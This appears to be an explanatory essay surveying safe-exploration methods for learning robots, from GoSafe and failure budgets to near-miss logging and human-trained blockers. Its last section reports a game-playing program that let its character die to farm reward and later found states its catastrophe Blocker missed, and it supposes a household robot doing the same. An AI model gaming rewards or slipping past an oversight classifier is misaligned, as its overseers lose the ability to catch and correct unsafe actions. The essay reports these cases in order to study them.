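2. *Safe exploration over starting states.* The robot also starts in other states, for example already rolling or with the tea already in motion. GoSafe runs the most uncertain certified pair that could enlarge the safe set. It isn't looking for better performance here, only for more states from which some policy is safe.
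3. *Global search.* GoSafe may now choose any policy on its list, certified or not, but the robot must start in a state that has a known backup. The robot monitors its state during the run and switches to a backup if it reaches the border of the safe set.

A state is on the border if it has a certified policy but at least one neighbouring state has none. At 0.85 m/s, the tea would climb with each bump until the robot reached a border state and braked. At 1.1 m/s, the robot would pass through the bad range quickly, the tea would settle, and the robot would arrive without using the backup. GoSafe would then add 1.1 m/s to the safe set and return to stage one to explore the speeds around it.

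Baumann and colleagues explain why stage two has to come before stage three. Early on, the robot knows very few states from which it can recover, so a global search would be interrupted repeatedly.

An aborted run doesn't prove that the policy was dangerous. The robot may have stopped only because it had not yet learned how to recover from the next state. GoSafe stores the policy, its starting state and the state in which the backup took over, and for now it does not try that policy from that starting state again. Whenever the safe set grows, GoSafe checks whether the state in which the backup took over is still on the border. If not, it deletes the entry, and a later search may try the policy again. An overcautious abort therefore delays a good policy but need not rule it out permanently. An aborted run is also a near-miss, and other methods use such runs as training labels.

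### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers safety. It makes SafeOpt's assumptions about smoothness, complexity, noise and the initial safe set, and also assumes that the system moves continuously. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial violates a constraint at any moment, including trials that are aborted.

The proof assumes that the system moves continuously, so it must reach the border of the safe set before it can leave. At the border, at least one policy has a certified margin of Lₓ·μ or more, which is enough to cover the rounding error. The future depends only on the present state, so this policy works however the robot got there. A robot can therefore use braking it tested in one kind of run to recover during another.

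The second theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, GoSafe gets within a chosen precision ε of the best-performing policy in its reachable set. This set is larger than SafeOpt's. It is built by repeatedly adding the policies that certified steps can reach and those that start in a state with a backup and never touch the border on the way.

This is the best policy overall only if the best policy's path from the nominal start also stays within the states from which the robot can learn to recover, without touching their border. Suppose the best way to start is a quick push that sends the tea to within a millimetre of the rim before it settles. The run is safe, but no known backup works from its most dangerous moment. GoSafe therefore aborts it every time, and the robot never learns that the tea would have stayed in the mug.

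The theorems also assume that the robot watches its state continuously. Since real sensors deliver readings at intervals, Baumann and colleagues let the backup take over at a set distance from the border. That distance has to suit the system's speed and the measurement rate.

### The pendulum experiment

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced at its end. They tuned two numbers that set how strongly the motor reacts to the angle of the pole and to the angle of the arm. Both angles had to stay less than 90 degrees from their targets. The pole falls quickly, and the sensors gave only 50 readings a second, compared with the 1,000 typical in robotics.

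GoSafe first ran 20 iterations of stage one, which stayed in the first safe region, and then 100 iterations of stage two. In stage three, the backup ended most runs early, but eventually one run revealed a second safe region. GoSafe returned to stage one to explore it and found a controller with a slightly better reward. The team ran the whole algorithm several times, and the pole never dropped.

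They simplified the last search by always starting from the nominal state. They also entered every aborted run into the model with a reward and a margin of zero, and they used a fixed confidence width.

For comparison, Baumann and colleagues tried *expected improvement with constraints*, a form of Bayesian optimization that permits failures. It favours settings that should improve on the best result so far and marks down those that are likely to violate a constraint. It found a similar optimum after 28 iterations with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 iterations with 7 failures in another. These speeds are not directly comparable with GoSafe's, because for this method they assumed that results change ten times more gradually with the settings, which allowed faster exploration.

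The experiment shows that a robot can cross the gap on real hardware without a failure. But it took well over a hundred extra runs, and the improvement was small. If someone can just set the pole upright again, a handful of failures may be preferable to that many extra runs. For a robot carrying hot tea through a hallway with a toddler, the extra runs seem worthwhile, provided that the backup works there.

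### From a pole to a robot arm

GoSafe's second stage becomes impractical for larger systems. With 100 grid values for each number in the state, three numbers give a million states and six give a trillion. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed this stage. Whenever a certified run ends safely, the algorithm stores every measured state from that run together with the policy. The rest of the run was safe from each of those states, so the same policy can serve as a backup there. One run may provide dozens of backups without extra trials.

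During a global search, the robot compares its current state x with the stored pairs (aₛ, xₛ). It may continue only if at least one pair satisfies

l(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ·(|x − xₛ| + Ξ),

where Ξ is the furthest that the state can move before the next measurement. If no pair does, the robot switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin, l(aₛ) − Lₓ·|x − xₛ|.

Suppose, for example, that a stored backup has a margin of at least 12 mm, and each millimetre of difference from the stored tea height reduces that margin by at most 2 mm. If the tea can move 1 mm between readings, the backup covers heights up to 12/2 − 1 = 5 mm away from the stored height. Beyond that, the robot needs another backup or must abort.

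Sukhija and colleagues prove the same kind of safety guarantee for GoSafeOpt as for GoSafe. They also prove that GoSafeOpt finds the best safe policy to within ε if it can discover a safe region that leads there, which again requires a path close to states that already have backups. They argue that good policies often visit much the same states as other safe policies. This is plausible for an arm that follows one path with different degrees of stiffness, but less plausible for the mug. Slow runs contain no states at 1.1 m/s, so GoSafeOpt would probably abort while the robot was still speeding up. GoSafe's slower second stage could learn to brake from those speeds, but someone would have to bring the robot into each starting state.

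The main tests used a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. Six numbers described the position and velocity of its hand, too many for GoSafe. In simulation, each task had 20 independent runs of 200 iterations:

- In the first task, the arm had to reach a target. A grid search, which would have been unsafe on hardware, confirmed that there was a separate safe region. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting policy, while GoSafeOpt found the other region and came very close to the best value on the grid. On average, 99.9% of its evaluations were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The violations happened during the certified stage, not while the robot was relying on a backup.
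- In the second task, the arm had to follow a path quickly. GoSafeOpt had no unsafe evaluations. Expected improvement with constraints performed about as well but averaged more than fifteen.

On the real arm, Sukhija and colleagues used GoSafeOpt to tune three stiffness settings while the hand followed a path near a wall. Three runs of 50 iterations each produced no violations. The sensors measured the state 250 times a second, and the program checked 100 times a second whether a backup was still available. In some trials, the hand moved toward the wall until a backup turned it away. GoSafeOpt found a better policy than a version of SafeOpt built for more parameters. In two of the three directions, it chose a stiffness 20% above the manufacturer's reference, the highest value allowed, and tracked the path more closely.

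These results support the idea of a tested way back, though three runs on one arm are a small sample. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real task had separate safe regions, so it is unclear whether the arm crossed a gap between regions or found a shortcut within one.

Earlier safe paths can also help when people supply the warnings. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning system triggers a controller that steers the robot towards a path it has already followed safely, which reduced errors. When the controller instead treated the suspicious region as forbidden or penalized it, the errors moved to the corners of obstacles.

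### Starting from a cautious policy

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt tune a few numbers, while *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning with neural networks. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious *prior policy* from a simulator or recorded data. This policy may be slow, but the safety proof assumes that it meets the constraint under every model of the robot that still seems plausible.

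SOOPER measures safety as a cost that builds up during a run and must stay within a budget d on average. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and then hands over to the prior. If the sum is below d, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the prior takes control. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the robot goes ahead if the estimate is 5 but not if it is 6. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the prior takes over earlier in situations where the model is more uncertain.

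Between real runs, the learning policy practises in a learned model of the robot and its surroundings. It can try dangerous actions there, but a practice run ends when the prior would have taken over, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would still have earned. The policy therefore learns to avoid interventions when it can do better safely. An extra reward for visiting uncertain situations makes it gather information while it learns the task, so it needs no separate exploration phase.

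Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, and that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over enough episodes. In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior, SOOPER stayed within the measured limits throughout. They then tested it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, with control at 60 Hz and delays in the motors and measurements. Across five repetitions, SOOPER kept to the constraint throughout training, and its final policy earned roughly twice the prior's reward.

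The guarantee is weaker than GoSafe's because it limits only the *expected* total cost. If every run that spills tea costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, the robot can satisfy the constraint and still spill tea in one run out of ten. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states and learning without resets to future work, though a robot in an occupied home would need both.

### Exploring when no safe action is left

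*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a robot has no backup and its model is too uncertain to certify any action as safe. The method starts from a *control barrier function*, whose value h is zero or more in safe states. For a car following another, h is the distance between them minus 1.8 times the following car's speed.

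A safety filter checks the model's lower bound on how h will change under each proposed action, and replaces the action if h might fall too fast. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall. When the model is very uncertain, it's possible that no action will pass this test. The robot then takes the action with the highest *upper* bound, the one that would be safest if the model's optimistic estimate were right. It holds that action briefly, measures the result, updates the model and checks whether any action now passes. The filter keeps a reserve, so this exploration begins before the robot reaches the limit.

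If measurements come often enough, the method keeps the system safe with probability at least 1 − δ and stops exploring after a finite number of measurements. In simulation, the filter could rely on certified actions again after about 6 seconds for the car and about 2 seconds for a drone. Capone and colleagues also ran 100 simulations for each system at various measurement rates. Failures occurred at low measurement rates, but less often than with random exploration.

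The two detailed examples used 100,000 measurements a second, 400 times as many as the Panda arm's sensors provided. The method also assumes a barrier function that is valid for the real system, meaning that some action can always keep h from falling too fast, by a small margin. The robot does not have to know which action that is, but someone has to know that one exists, which may be uncertain in a home.

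### What a backup can rescue at home

A backup policy works well for a sloshing mug because the tea rises before it spills, slower driving usually calms it, and a sensor can measure its height. After an abort, the robot is still in the hallway with a full mug and can try again.

Suppose the robot puts a glass on a high shelf. It can pull the glass back until its fingers open. Once the glass is falling, nothing the robot has practised will recover it, and it falls 90 cm to the floor in less than half a second. In GoSafe's terms, the falling glass is a state without a certified policy, so the border must come before the release. If the robot always turns back at that border, it never learns whether the glass would have stood safely in the new place. It also can't rely on having succeeded a little further in, because moving the glass one more centimetre towards the edge may topple it.

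A designer can sometimes make the release more gradual. The robot could lower the glass until the shelf carries its weight, open its fingers by a millimetre and grip again if the glass tips. A backup can then undo part of the release, but no similar change would let it recover hot water that has already left the kettle.

Sensing delay can make even a good backup fail. In the invented GoSafeOpt example, tea that swings 10 mm above and below its resting level four times a second moves up to 1 mm between readings at 250 Hz. If each reading arrives three intervals late, the tea may have moved another 3 mm, and the backup covers a difference of only 2 mm instead of 5. With a delay of six intervals, or 24 milliseconds, it covers nothing. An ordinary camera that takes 30 pictures a second has a longer gap than that between pictures. A model of the sloshing could predict the missing movement, but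 the tea's safety would then depend on the accuracy of the prediction. Noisy readings also require extra distance. Sukhija and colleagues show how to add it to Ξ, which introduces a further small probability of error.

The proofs for GoSafe and GoSafeOpt assume that the measured state contains everything that affects what happens next. The loose floorboard breaks this assumption, because the robot's measurements may not reveal it. The robot then chooses a backup that worked on the level floor, and the board kicks as the robot brakes. A wet patch that lengthens the braking distance also breaks the assumption, as does a child behind the sofa who is about to run out. Adding these things to the state would help only if the robot could detect them in time.

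Recent work on less predictable surroundings hasn't settled the problem. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) presents a method for exploring places where the same action can have different results, and for handling unknown objects. It suggests the method could be extended by restoring a condition from earlier work, that the robot must be able to get back safely.

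## Accepting a limited number of cheap failures

GoSafe used well over a hundred extra runs to keep a pole from falling, although someone could have set it upright again. When a failure is this easy to undo, a robot may learn faster by failing a few times.

Some household failures are just as minor, or people can make them so. The robot could practise with cold water in a plastic mug shaped like the real one, in a hallway with the doors closed. A spill would then take a minute to wipe up.

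The robot also learns a lot from each spill. Suppose the water spills at every speed above some limit and at none below it, and the limit lies between 0.2 and 1.4 m/s. If the robot always tries the middle of the remaining range, six runs narrow the range to less than 0.02 m/s, with spills in about three of them. The result applies fairly well to tea, because the sloshing frequency depends mainly on the shape of the mug and how full it is. Hot tea is thinner than cold water and keeps sloshing slightly longer, so the robot should stay a little below the measured limit when it carries tea.

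### When a crash returns no measurement

Halving the range works for one number and one limit. With several numbers to tune, the robot needs a model that predicts how well different settings will perform, and a crash often provides no data for it. Stenger and colleagues list such *crash constraints* separately from constrained and safe Bayesian optimization. The usual remedy is to make up a bad score for every crashed run. If the score is too mild, the optimizer keeps trying dangerous settings, but if it is too harsh, it lowers the predictions for good settings nearby.

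After a crash, Marco and colleagues update only the model of the constraint, not the performance model. Their robot, Solo, was a light four-legged machine that had to learn to jump as high as possible. High jumps need a lot of current. If the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut all the motors down, and the robot lands badly. After a successful jump, the team knew the height and the current, but after a failed one they knew only that it had failed.

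Let g(x) be the total peak current with setting x, and let c be the unknown limit, so that the safety margin is c − g(x). In the picture of a Gaussian process as a collection of candidate curves, a successful jump takes weight away from the curves that miss the measured current, and removes those that lie above c at that setting. A crash removes the curves that lie *below* c there and treats all the values above c as equally likely. The model therefore combines regression on the successes with classification of the crashes. What remains is no longer an exact Gaussian process, so the program approximates it with one. The predicted chance of a safe jump is then

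Φ((c − μ(x)) / σ(x)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With an invented limit of 112 A, a prediction of 104 A and a standard deviation of 4 A, the chance is 98%. If the standard deviation is 8 A, it falls to 84%.

The program also estimates c by finding the limit that best explains the whole record, starting from the assumption that c is somewhat above the highest current measured in a successful jump. To choose the next trial, it scores each setting by multiplying the expected improvement in height by the chance of a safe jump. A setting with an expected improvement of 4 cm and a 50% chance of success therefore scores about the same as one with an expected improvement of 2 cm and near-certain success.

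Solo made 50 jumps while the program tuned four numbers that set how strongly the hips and knees reacted to errors. Ten failures clustered in one corner of the range, where the reactions to position errors were strongest. The best jump, the 26th, came from a setting close to that corner. It lifted the robot's body to an average of 78 cm over ten repeats, compared with 65 cm after manual tuning and 25 cm at rest. The estimated current limit was 112.34 A, and the best jump drew about 104.5 A. Marco and colleagues point out that guessing the limit too low might have kept the search away from the best jumps.

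They suggest storing the estimated limit for the robot's later safety mechanisms, which would be a good use of ten crashes. But on artificial test functions, the estimate was slightly too high on average, which can make dangerous settings look safe. A later program should therefore stay somewhat below the stored limit.

On the same test functions, the method failed less often than three ways of inventing a penalty. With ten numbers to tune, 78% of its trials were safe, compared with about half for the others. With six, the gap was smaller, at 69% compared with about 64%. SafeOpt, which the team could run only on the function with two numbers, had no failures, but it never left the region where it started and so missed better regions.

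### Spending a failure budget

Multiplying by the chance of success makes crashes less attractive, but it does not limit their number. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) set a limit in advance in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*. Their search is given a number of trials and a failure budget, and it does not need a safe setting to start from. In one of their examples, an industrial drill, a few bad settings may break drill bits, but the operator learns to drill faster.

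The name comes from how the search scores settings. An excursion is a stretch in which a curve lies beyond some level. If the level is close to the best attainable value, the curve can cross it only near the optimum, so the search favours settings where the model predicts a steep crossing. At first the model's estimate of the best value is very uncertain, and the search tries settings far from its data. Later the level moves closer to the best result so far, and the trials move closer to the setting that produced it.

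A second number, ρ, is the required probability that a trial is safe. If ρ is above 50%, the search considers only settings whose probability of being safe is at least ρ. If ρ is 50% or lower, the search considers every setting and multiplies each setting's score by its probability of being safe, which allows jumps into unexplored regions. Until the search has found a safe region, it uses this second rule whatever the value of ρ.

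The number ρ changes after every trial. Let z be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to ρ, so that ρ = Φ(z). The update is

z ← z + (z_safe − z) · F/b + (z_risk − z) · b/(2n),

where F is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, b is the number of failures left, and n is the number of trials left. The two targets, z_safe and z_risk, correspond to probabilities of 99% and 1%. The first correction makes the search more careful after a failure, and it grows as the budget shrinks. The second slowly makes the search bolder again.

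Suppose the water-carrying robot has 50 runs left and a ρ of 10%, which is the starting value in the paper. It then spills. How it continues depends on the budget:

| Spills left after this one | New ρ | Next run |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16% | may jump to an unexplored speed |
| 4 | 34% | may jump |
| 3 | 46% | may jump |
| 2 | 69% | must be at least 69% likely to be safe |
| 1 | 99% | must be at least 99% likely to be safe |
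| 0 | 99% | the same, until the last run |

The robot may jump again once ρ falls below 50%, which takes nine clean runs if it has two spills left and about 37 if it has one.

Under the second correction, the search sets ρ to 1% whenever the budget allows more failures than there are trials left, because it would gain nothing by saving failures. A drill operator may accept this, but a household would rather avoid puddles even when the budget allows them.

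The budget is also not a strict limit. Once it is used up, the search continues with trials that may each carry a 1% risk of failure. Over 50 trials at that risk, the chance of at least one more failure is about 40%, even if the model is right. The limit is guaranteed only if exploration stops when the budget reaches zero.

In tests with 100 trials and a budget of ten failures, Marco and colleagues compared excursion search with two methods that ignore the budget and must stop when it runs out. On a function with six numbers to tune, excursion search produced 90 safe results on average, against 68 and 61 for the other methods. Its best settings were also better on average, though the results varied widely. With ten numbers to tune, it produced 28 safe results, against 15 and 16, and the differences in quality were small. It also found a better controller for a cart that balances a pole, with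 a budget of 15 failures. All of these tests were simulated, so the method still lacks hardware evidence like that from Solo's jumps.

### Learning how much room for error is left

The methods so far judge a setting for a whole run. Heim and colleagues instead judge single moments. Their safety measure is the size of the set of actions that, from a given state, still allow the robot to avoid failure from then on. When the mug is standing still, the robot can pull away gently or quickly, or stay where it is, so the measure is high. If the tea is just below the rim, perhaps only one way of braking will keep it in, so the measure is close to zero, and it reaches zero once a spill is unavoidable.

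No sensor can measure this quantity, so the robot has to build it up from its own estimates. After each action, it estimates how many safe actions are available in the state it has reached and stores that number as the value of the action it just took. After a failure, it stores zero. An action that causes a spill therefore gets zero first. Once every action in a state has zero, any action that leads to that state gets zero too, so the zeros spread backwards from the failure.

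Heim and colleagues use a Gaussian process to fill in the values between trials, and draw two boundaries from it. The program uses the optimistic boundary to determine which actions count as safe when it computes the measure, so that it does not reject good actions too early. It uses the cautious boundary to limit what the robot may do. The robot takes the action within the cautious boundary whose value is most uncertain, or, if there is none, the action most likely to be safe. Both boundaries become stricter over time.

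They tried this on two simulated systems, a hovering spaceship and a simple model of a running leg. In both, 8% of the trials failed, which is about 20 failures in 250 trials for the spaceship and 40 in 500 for the leg. The runner found the edge of the safe region with few or no failures where the measure shrank gradually towards it, but had to fail many times where the measure ended abruptly.

The method can guarantee safety only once the measure has converged, and the proof that unsafe actions end up with a value of zero assumes unlimited random trials, including those that end in failure. Heim and colleagues recommend it for failures that are "costly but not critical", for example in soft robots and smaller legged ones. The method's advantage is that it needs neither a model of the robot nor a known backup.

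### Safety critics need many violations

A *safety critic* is a neural network that takes a state and a proposed action and predicts the risk of a future violation. If the predicted risk is too high, a separate recovery policy takes control. Neural networks can handle more complicated situations than a Gaussian process over a few numbers, but they need far more examples. Some of those examples must be unsafe, because a critic trained only on safe actions can't learn what distinguishes them from unsafe ones.

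*Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) trained a critic for a robot arm that pushes a peg through a maze by touch alone. A contact force above 30 N counts as a violation. The critic checks every small step of a movement and can interrupt it, whereas critics in earlier methods of this kind check each large movement once, before it begins.

A discount factor makes distant violations count for less. With Bresa's factor of 0.675, a violation that is certain to happen counts as 0.68 one step ahead, 0.46 two steps ahead and 0.31 three steps ahead. The reflex triggers above 0.45, so the critic can trigger it only about two steps before a violation.

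Before the arm began to learn its task, Zhang and colleagues gave the critic 50,000 recorded transitions from random movements in a simulator. The force exceeded the limit in 6,034 of them, about 12%. For a second, simpler task, they threw away safe examples until violations made up at least 5% of the data, because the critic would otherwise have had too few violations to learn from.

Training on the maze then caused more violations. Over 500 attempts, Bresa averaged about 166 violations and 82 successes, while the older method averaged 271 violations and 11 successes. The best of twelve trained versions later completed 196 of 200 simulated runs, with two violations. After further training in the simulator, it ran on a real Franka arm without any adjustment. It completed all ten runs without a violation, including some with added obstacles or a person pushing the arm with a stick. Ten runs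 are limited evidence, because an arm that broke the limit in one run out of five would still have about an 11% chance of getting through ten without a violation.

The 6,034 violations were recorded before training started. If each had been a puddle that took a minute to wipe up, the cleaning would have taken about 100 hours. No sensible limit on failures in a home would allow that many. A critic therefore has to get most of its failures in a simulator, and the quality of its warnings is limited by how accurately the simulator models what goes wrong.

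### One collision, one rule

The robots in Huang and colleagues' system, RAX, learned from far fewer failures. The language model behind the coding agent stays fixed, and the agent stores what it learns in code and notes. It needed only one accident to add a new rule in each of the two cases described earlier, the collisions with a cabinet and with a camera, presumably because the language model already had some general knowledge about collisions.

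The mobile robot hit the cabinet while tidying a corner of a laboratory. Software that the agent could not change had checked the movement against the robot's workspace, joint limits and loads, and for collisions with its own body, but not with furniture. A human operator had to enable the robot before it could move and could halt it at any moment. The operator stayed with it throughout, gave advice and reset the room before each of three trials. The collision happened in the first trial, and no damage to the cabinet was reported. In the other two, with the swept-area check in place, the robot again completed all six parts of the job.

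The arm's collision did more harm. While the arm was learning to put a banana into an air fryer, it hit something hard enough to shift two cameras, and a safety stop ended the run. The agent calculated the new position of one camera by comparing pictures from before and after, which left errors of 2 to 9 mm at fixed landmarks. It stopped using the other camera, which had moved too far. Later versions of the program kept the arm out of marked zones around the cameras. Of the eight runs that followed, four succeeded without help, including one with the fryer moved and one with it turned.

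These later runs show that the rules did not prevent the robots from doing their work. They are weaker evidence that the rules prevent accidents, because Huang and colleagues describe no trial that repeated the dangerous movement with and without the rule. The rules are also narrow. The arm's program checks for clearance from the fryer, the table and the cameras, but not from a person leaning over the table. At least one useful rule came from the operator rather than the agent. When the mobile robot squatted to lift a bucket, the load on one wrist stopped it, and the operator suggested standing up first.

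A rule from the simulated humanoid that steps over a bar has better evidence behind it. The humanoid got across in all 27 attempts when its rear foot started less than 35.5 cm from the bar, but fell in 4 of 13 attempts when the foot started between 35.5 and 42 cm away. The agent wrote these counts next to the limit in its code. Collecting the same evidence on a real robot would have meant four real falls.

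### Counting failures or weighing them

A failure budget limits the number of failures regardless of their severity. In excursion search, every run that breaks at least one constraint uses one unit of the budget, whether the robot drips water on the floor or knocks over a child.

Deducting more points for serious failures does not solve the problem. Somebody would need a severity scale that compares puddles with burns, and the robot would lose the points only after the accident, so a robot with ten points left could still cause an accident worth a thousand.

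The budget should cover only failures whose worst outcome is known to be minor, with stricter methods for everything else. The robot in the closed hallway may spill water up to ten times. However many spills remain in the budget, it may try a speed only if it can also certify from its data that it will not tip over, or if a tested backup can stop it in time. The budgeted and strict constraints need separate models, so that a generous allowance for spills never permits anything worse.

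This works only if someone knows the worst outcome before the trial, and a record of minor failures can't establish that. After nine harmless puddles, a resident may slip on the tenth. As in the two-homes argument, the records would look the same in a home where everyone waits for the floor to dry and in one where somebody doesn't. The closed door, the plastic mug and the person with the cloth keep the harm small. The residents would also have to agree to the trials.

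By this standard, the turn that hit the cabinet should have counted among the allowed failures only if the room was certain to stay empty or the base was too slow to hurt anyone, because the robot would have moved the same way with a toddler behind it. Cold water can stand in for tea, and a padded dummy could perhaps stand in for a child's body, but neither would show the robot how a real child moves when coming round the corner.

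## Learning from warnings that come before harm

A parent who sees a child running towards the corner can call out before the robot gets there. The robot can then learn, without hurting the child, that it was driving too fast for that corner.

Many household accidents have warning signs. For example, tea climbs the side of the mug before it spills, and people gasp, step back or reach for the stop button. A robot that records only whether an accident happened discards this information.

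### Recording the gap instead of the spill

Suppose the robot has carried the mug ten times at 0.6 m/s without spilling. If it records only "no spill" each time, it has weak evidence that the speed is safe, as with the ten clean runs of Bresa's real arm.

Now suppose the robot also stores the smallest gap between the tea and the rim in each run, and the ten gaps average 10 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.) A spill happens when the gap reaches zero, which is five standard deviations below the average. The same ten runs are now good evidence that spills at this speed are rare, as long as the gaps roughly follow a bell curve.

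To use such data, an engineer has to choose a margin, which should shrink before the constraint breaks and reach zero exactly when it does. The tilt of the mug would be a poor choice, because tea can slosh out of a level mug. For a robot turning next to a cabinet, the smallest distance between its base and the furniture would work. The sensor's speed also matters. If the tea swings 10 mm above and below its resting level four times a second, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second can miss the highest point by almost 1 mm. Every recorded gap between the tea and the rim may then be too large by that amount.

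The engineer also has to set the warning level for near-misses, preferably before the runs, because anyone who sets it afterwards can move it until the record looks good. Here it could be 6 mm, three times the run-to-run variation. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) went further and treated small gaps as violations. When they trained a simulated robot arm that was not supposed to touch anything, the limit was 2.5 cm between its tool and an obstacle.

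A count of near-misses means little without a count of runs, so the robot has to log its exposure as well:

| Speed (m/s) | Runs | Average smallest gap (mm) | Near-misses | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 88 | 10 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 31% |

The log should include the number of runs at each speed, because without it two near-misses at one speed and four at another look similar. The robot drove at 0.7 m/s only 13 times, so its four near-misses at that speed make up nearly a third of the runs, even though with the same bell curve only about one run in 4,000 would spill. The log should also include how full the mug was, which way the robot went and who was nearby, because any of these may explain a small gap.

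Runs that a person or a backup policy cuts short need special treatment. If the smallest gap was 5 mm when the run stopped, it might have shrunk further, so the entry should read "at most 5 mm". (Baumann and colleagues were more cautious and entered GoSafe's aborted runs with a margin of zero.)

The last step is to fit a curve and find where it crosses the warning level. In this example the average gap in millimetres follows the line 28 − 30v, where v is the speed in metres per second. The line reaches the 6 mm warning level at 0.73 m/s and zero at 0.93 m/s, the speed at which an average run would spill. A Gaussian process would fit less regular data.

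However, the estimate is only as accurate as the line. In the tiled hallway described earlier, the tea spills at 0.8 m/s, although the line predicts a gap of 4 mm at that speed. So the robot still needs a smoothness assumption or a tested backup before it goes faster.

### Data from close to the boundary

Most ordinary runs stay far from danger, so a model trained mainly on them may be wrong near danger, where accuracy matters most. In *A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation*, Cai and Liu (2026) measured how large this problem can be. They trained neural networks to predict the distance between two robot arms sharing a workspace. A negative distance means the arms overlap.

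In 100,000 randomly drawn arm positions, the arms overlapped or came within 5 cm of each other only 0.64% of the time. A second set of the same size included a position only if it added to a range of distances that was still poorly covered for some pair of arm segments. Over 98% of the positions in this set were overlaps or near-contacts.

The test used 2,000 new positions. The arms collided in 30% of them and were within 5 cm of each other in another 50%. An existing network called PairwiseNet, trained on the random positions, classified every collision as safe. When retrained on the boundary-focused set, with half as many passes through the data, it missed 16.47% of collisions. With somewhat longer training, it missed 7.48%. Cai and Liu's own network, trained with an extra penalty for predicting that a colliding pair is safe, missed 6.83%.

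The figure of 100% makes the random data look worse than they were. Given one colliding pair and one separate pair, the first network still predicted a smaller distance for the colliding pair about 92% of the time. But near contact its predictions were off by 18 cm on average, so it predicted distances above zero for colliding arms. Setting the warning to trigger at a predicted distance well above zero would probably have caught some of the collisions.

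Geometry software computed the distances in these near-misses without a robot having to experience them. It also computed distances for overlapping arms, a position real arms cannot reach. The experiment is good evidence for collecting data near the boundary, but its data came from both sides, so it doesn't show how well the network would have done with near-misses alone. Nobody has equally exact software for hot tea or toddlers, so a household robot would have to get more of its boundary data from measurements.

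It isn't obvious what should count as a near-miss between a robot and a person. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) offers a definition in TouchSafeBench, a benchmark of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. In this benchmark, a near-miss is a moment when the two are less than 1.5 m apart on the floor plan but do not touch within the warning period, which lasts up to about a second.

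The benchmark uses these near-misses to test for false alarms. Wang and colleagues showed short clips to three vision-language models, which take images and text as input, and asked whether a collision was about to happen. Given ordinary colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, the models wrongly predicted a collision in 77%, 64% and 34% of the near-misses. An overhead map of both paths reduced these rates to 34%, 28% and 6%, but it was a poor guide to whether the robot was already touching something. One human expert, who also had views from outside cameras, still raised a false alarm in 22% of the near-misses.

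A near-miss threshold of 1.5 m may suit a living room, but in a hallway one metre wide the robot would log every encounter as a near-miss, even when people walk past calmly. The distance that would remain if the robot braked at once might be a better margin there, because it accounts for the robot's speed.

### When a person blocks the action

A person can see some dangers coming even when no sensor can measure how close they are. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person's warnings could keep a learning program from making even one serious mistake. The tests used three Atari video games, each with one event defined as a catastrophe: the paddle entering a zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, the player shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and the bird dying on the first level in Road Runner.

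In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours as a program learned to play it. Whenever the program proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on the proposals and the person's decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting that it would block some harmless actions to reduce the chance of missing a catastrophic one. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the program trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

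In Pong and Space Invaders, the program learned to play well without any catastrophes. The Pong Blocker even stopped a program that had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, blocking did not prevent every death, but it reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues also trained programs that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one. These programs never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the program forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A robot that keeps learning may therefore need its blocker permanently.

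In Road Runner, the program could score more points by letting the bird die at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where points are easier to collect than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to run along the very top of the screen and wait in the corner for the coyote. The Blocker apparently missed the danger because the scene looked unlike its training examples. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been.

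A household robot could have the same problem. If it earns a reward for delivering hotter tea, its training favours any fast movement that the blocker fails to recognise as dangerous.

The cost in human time may be a bigger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 gives about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had it been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The safer a robot already is, the longer someone has to watch it before the blocker has enough examples.

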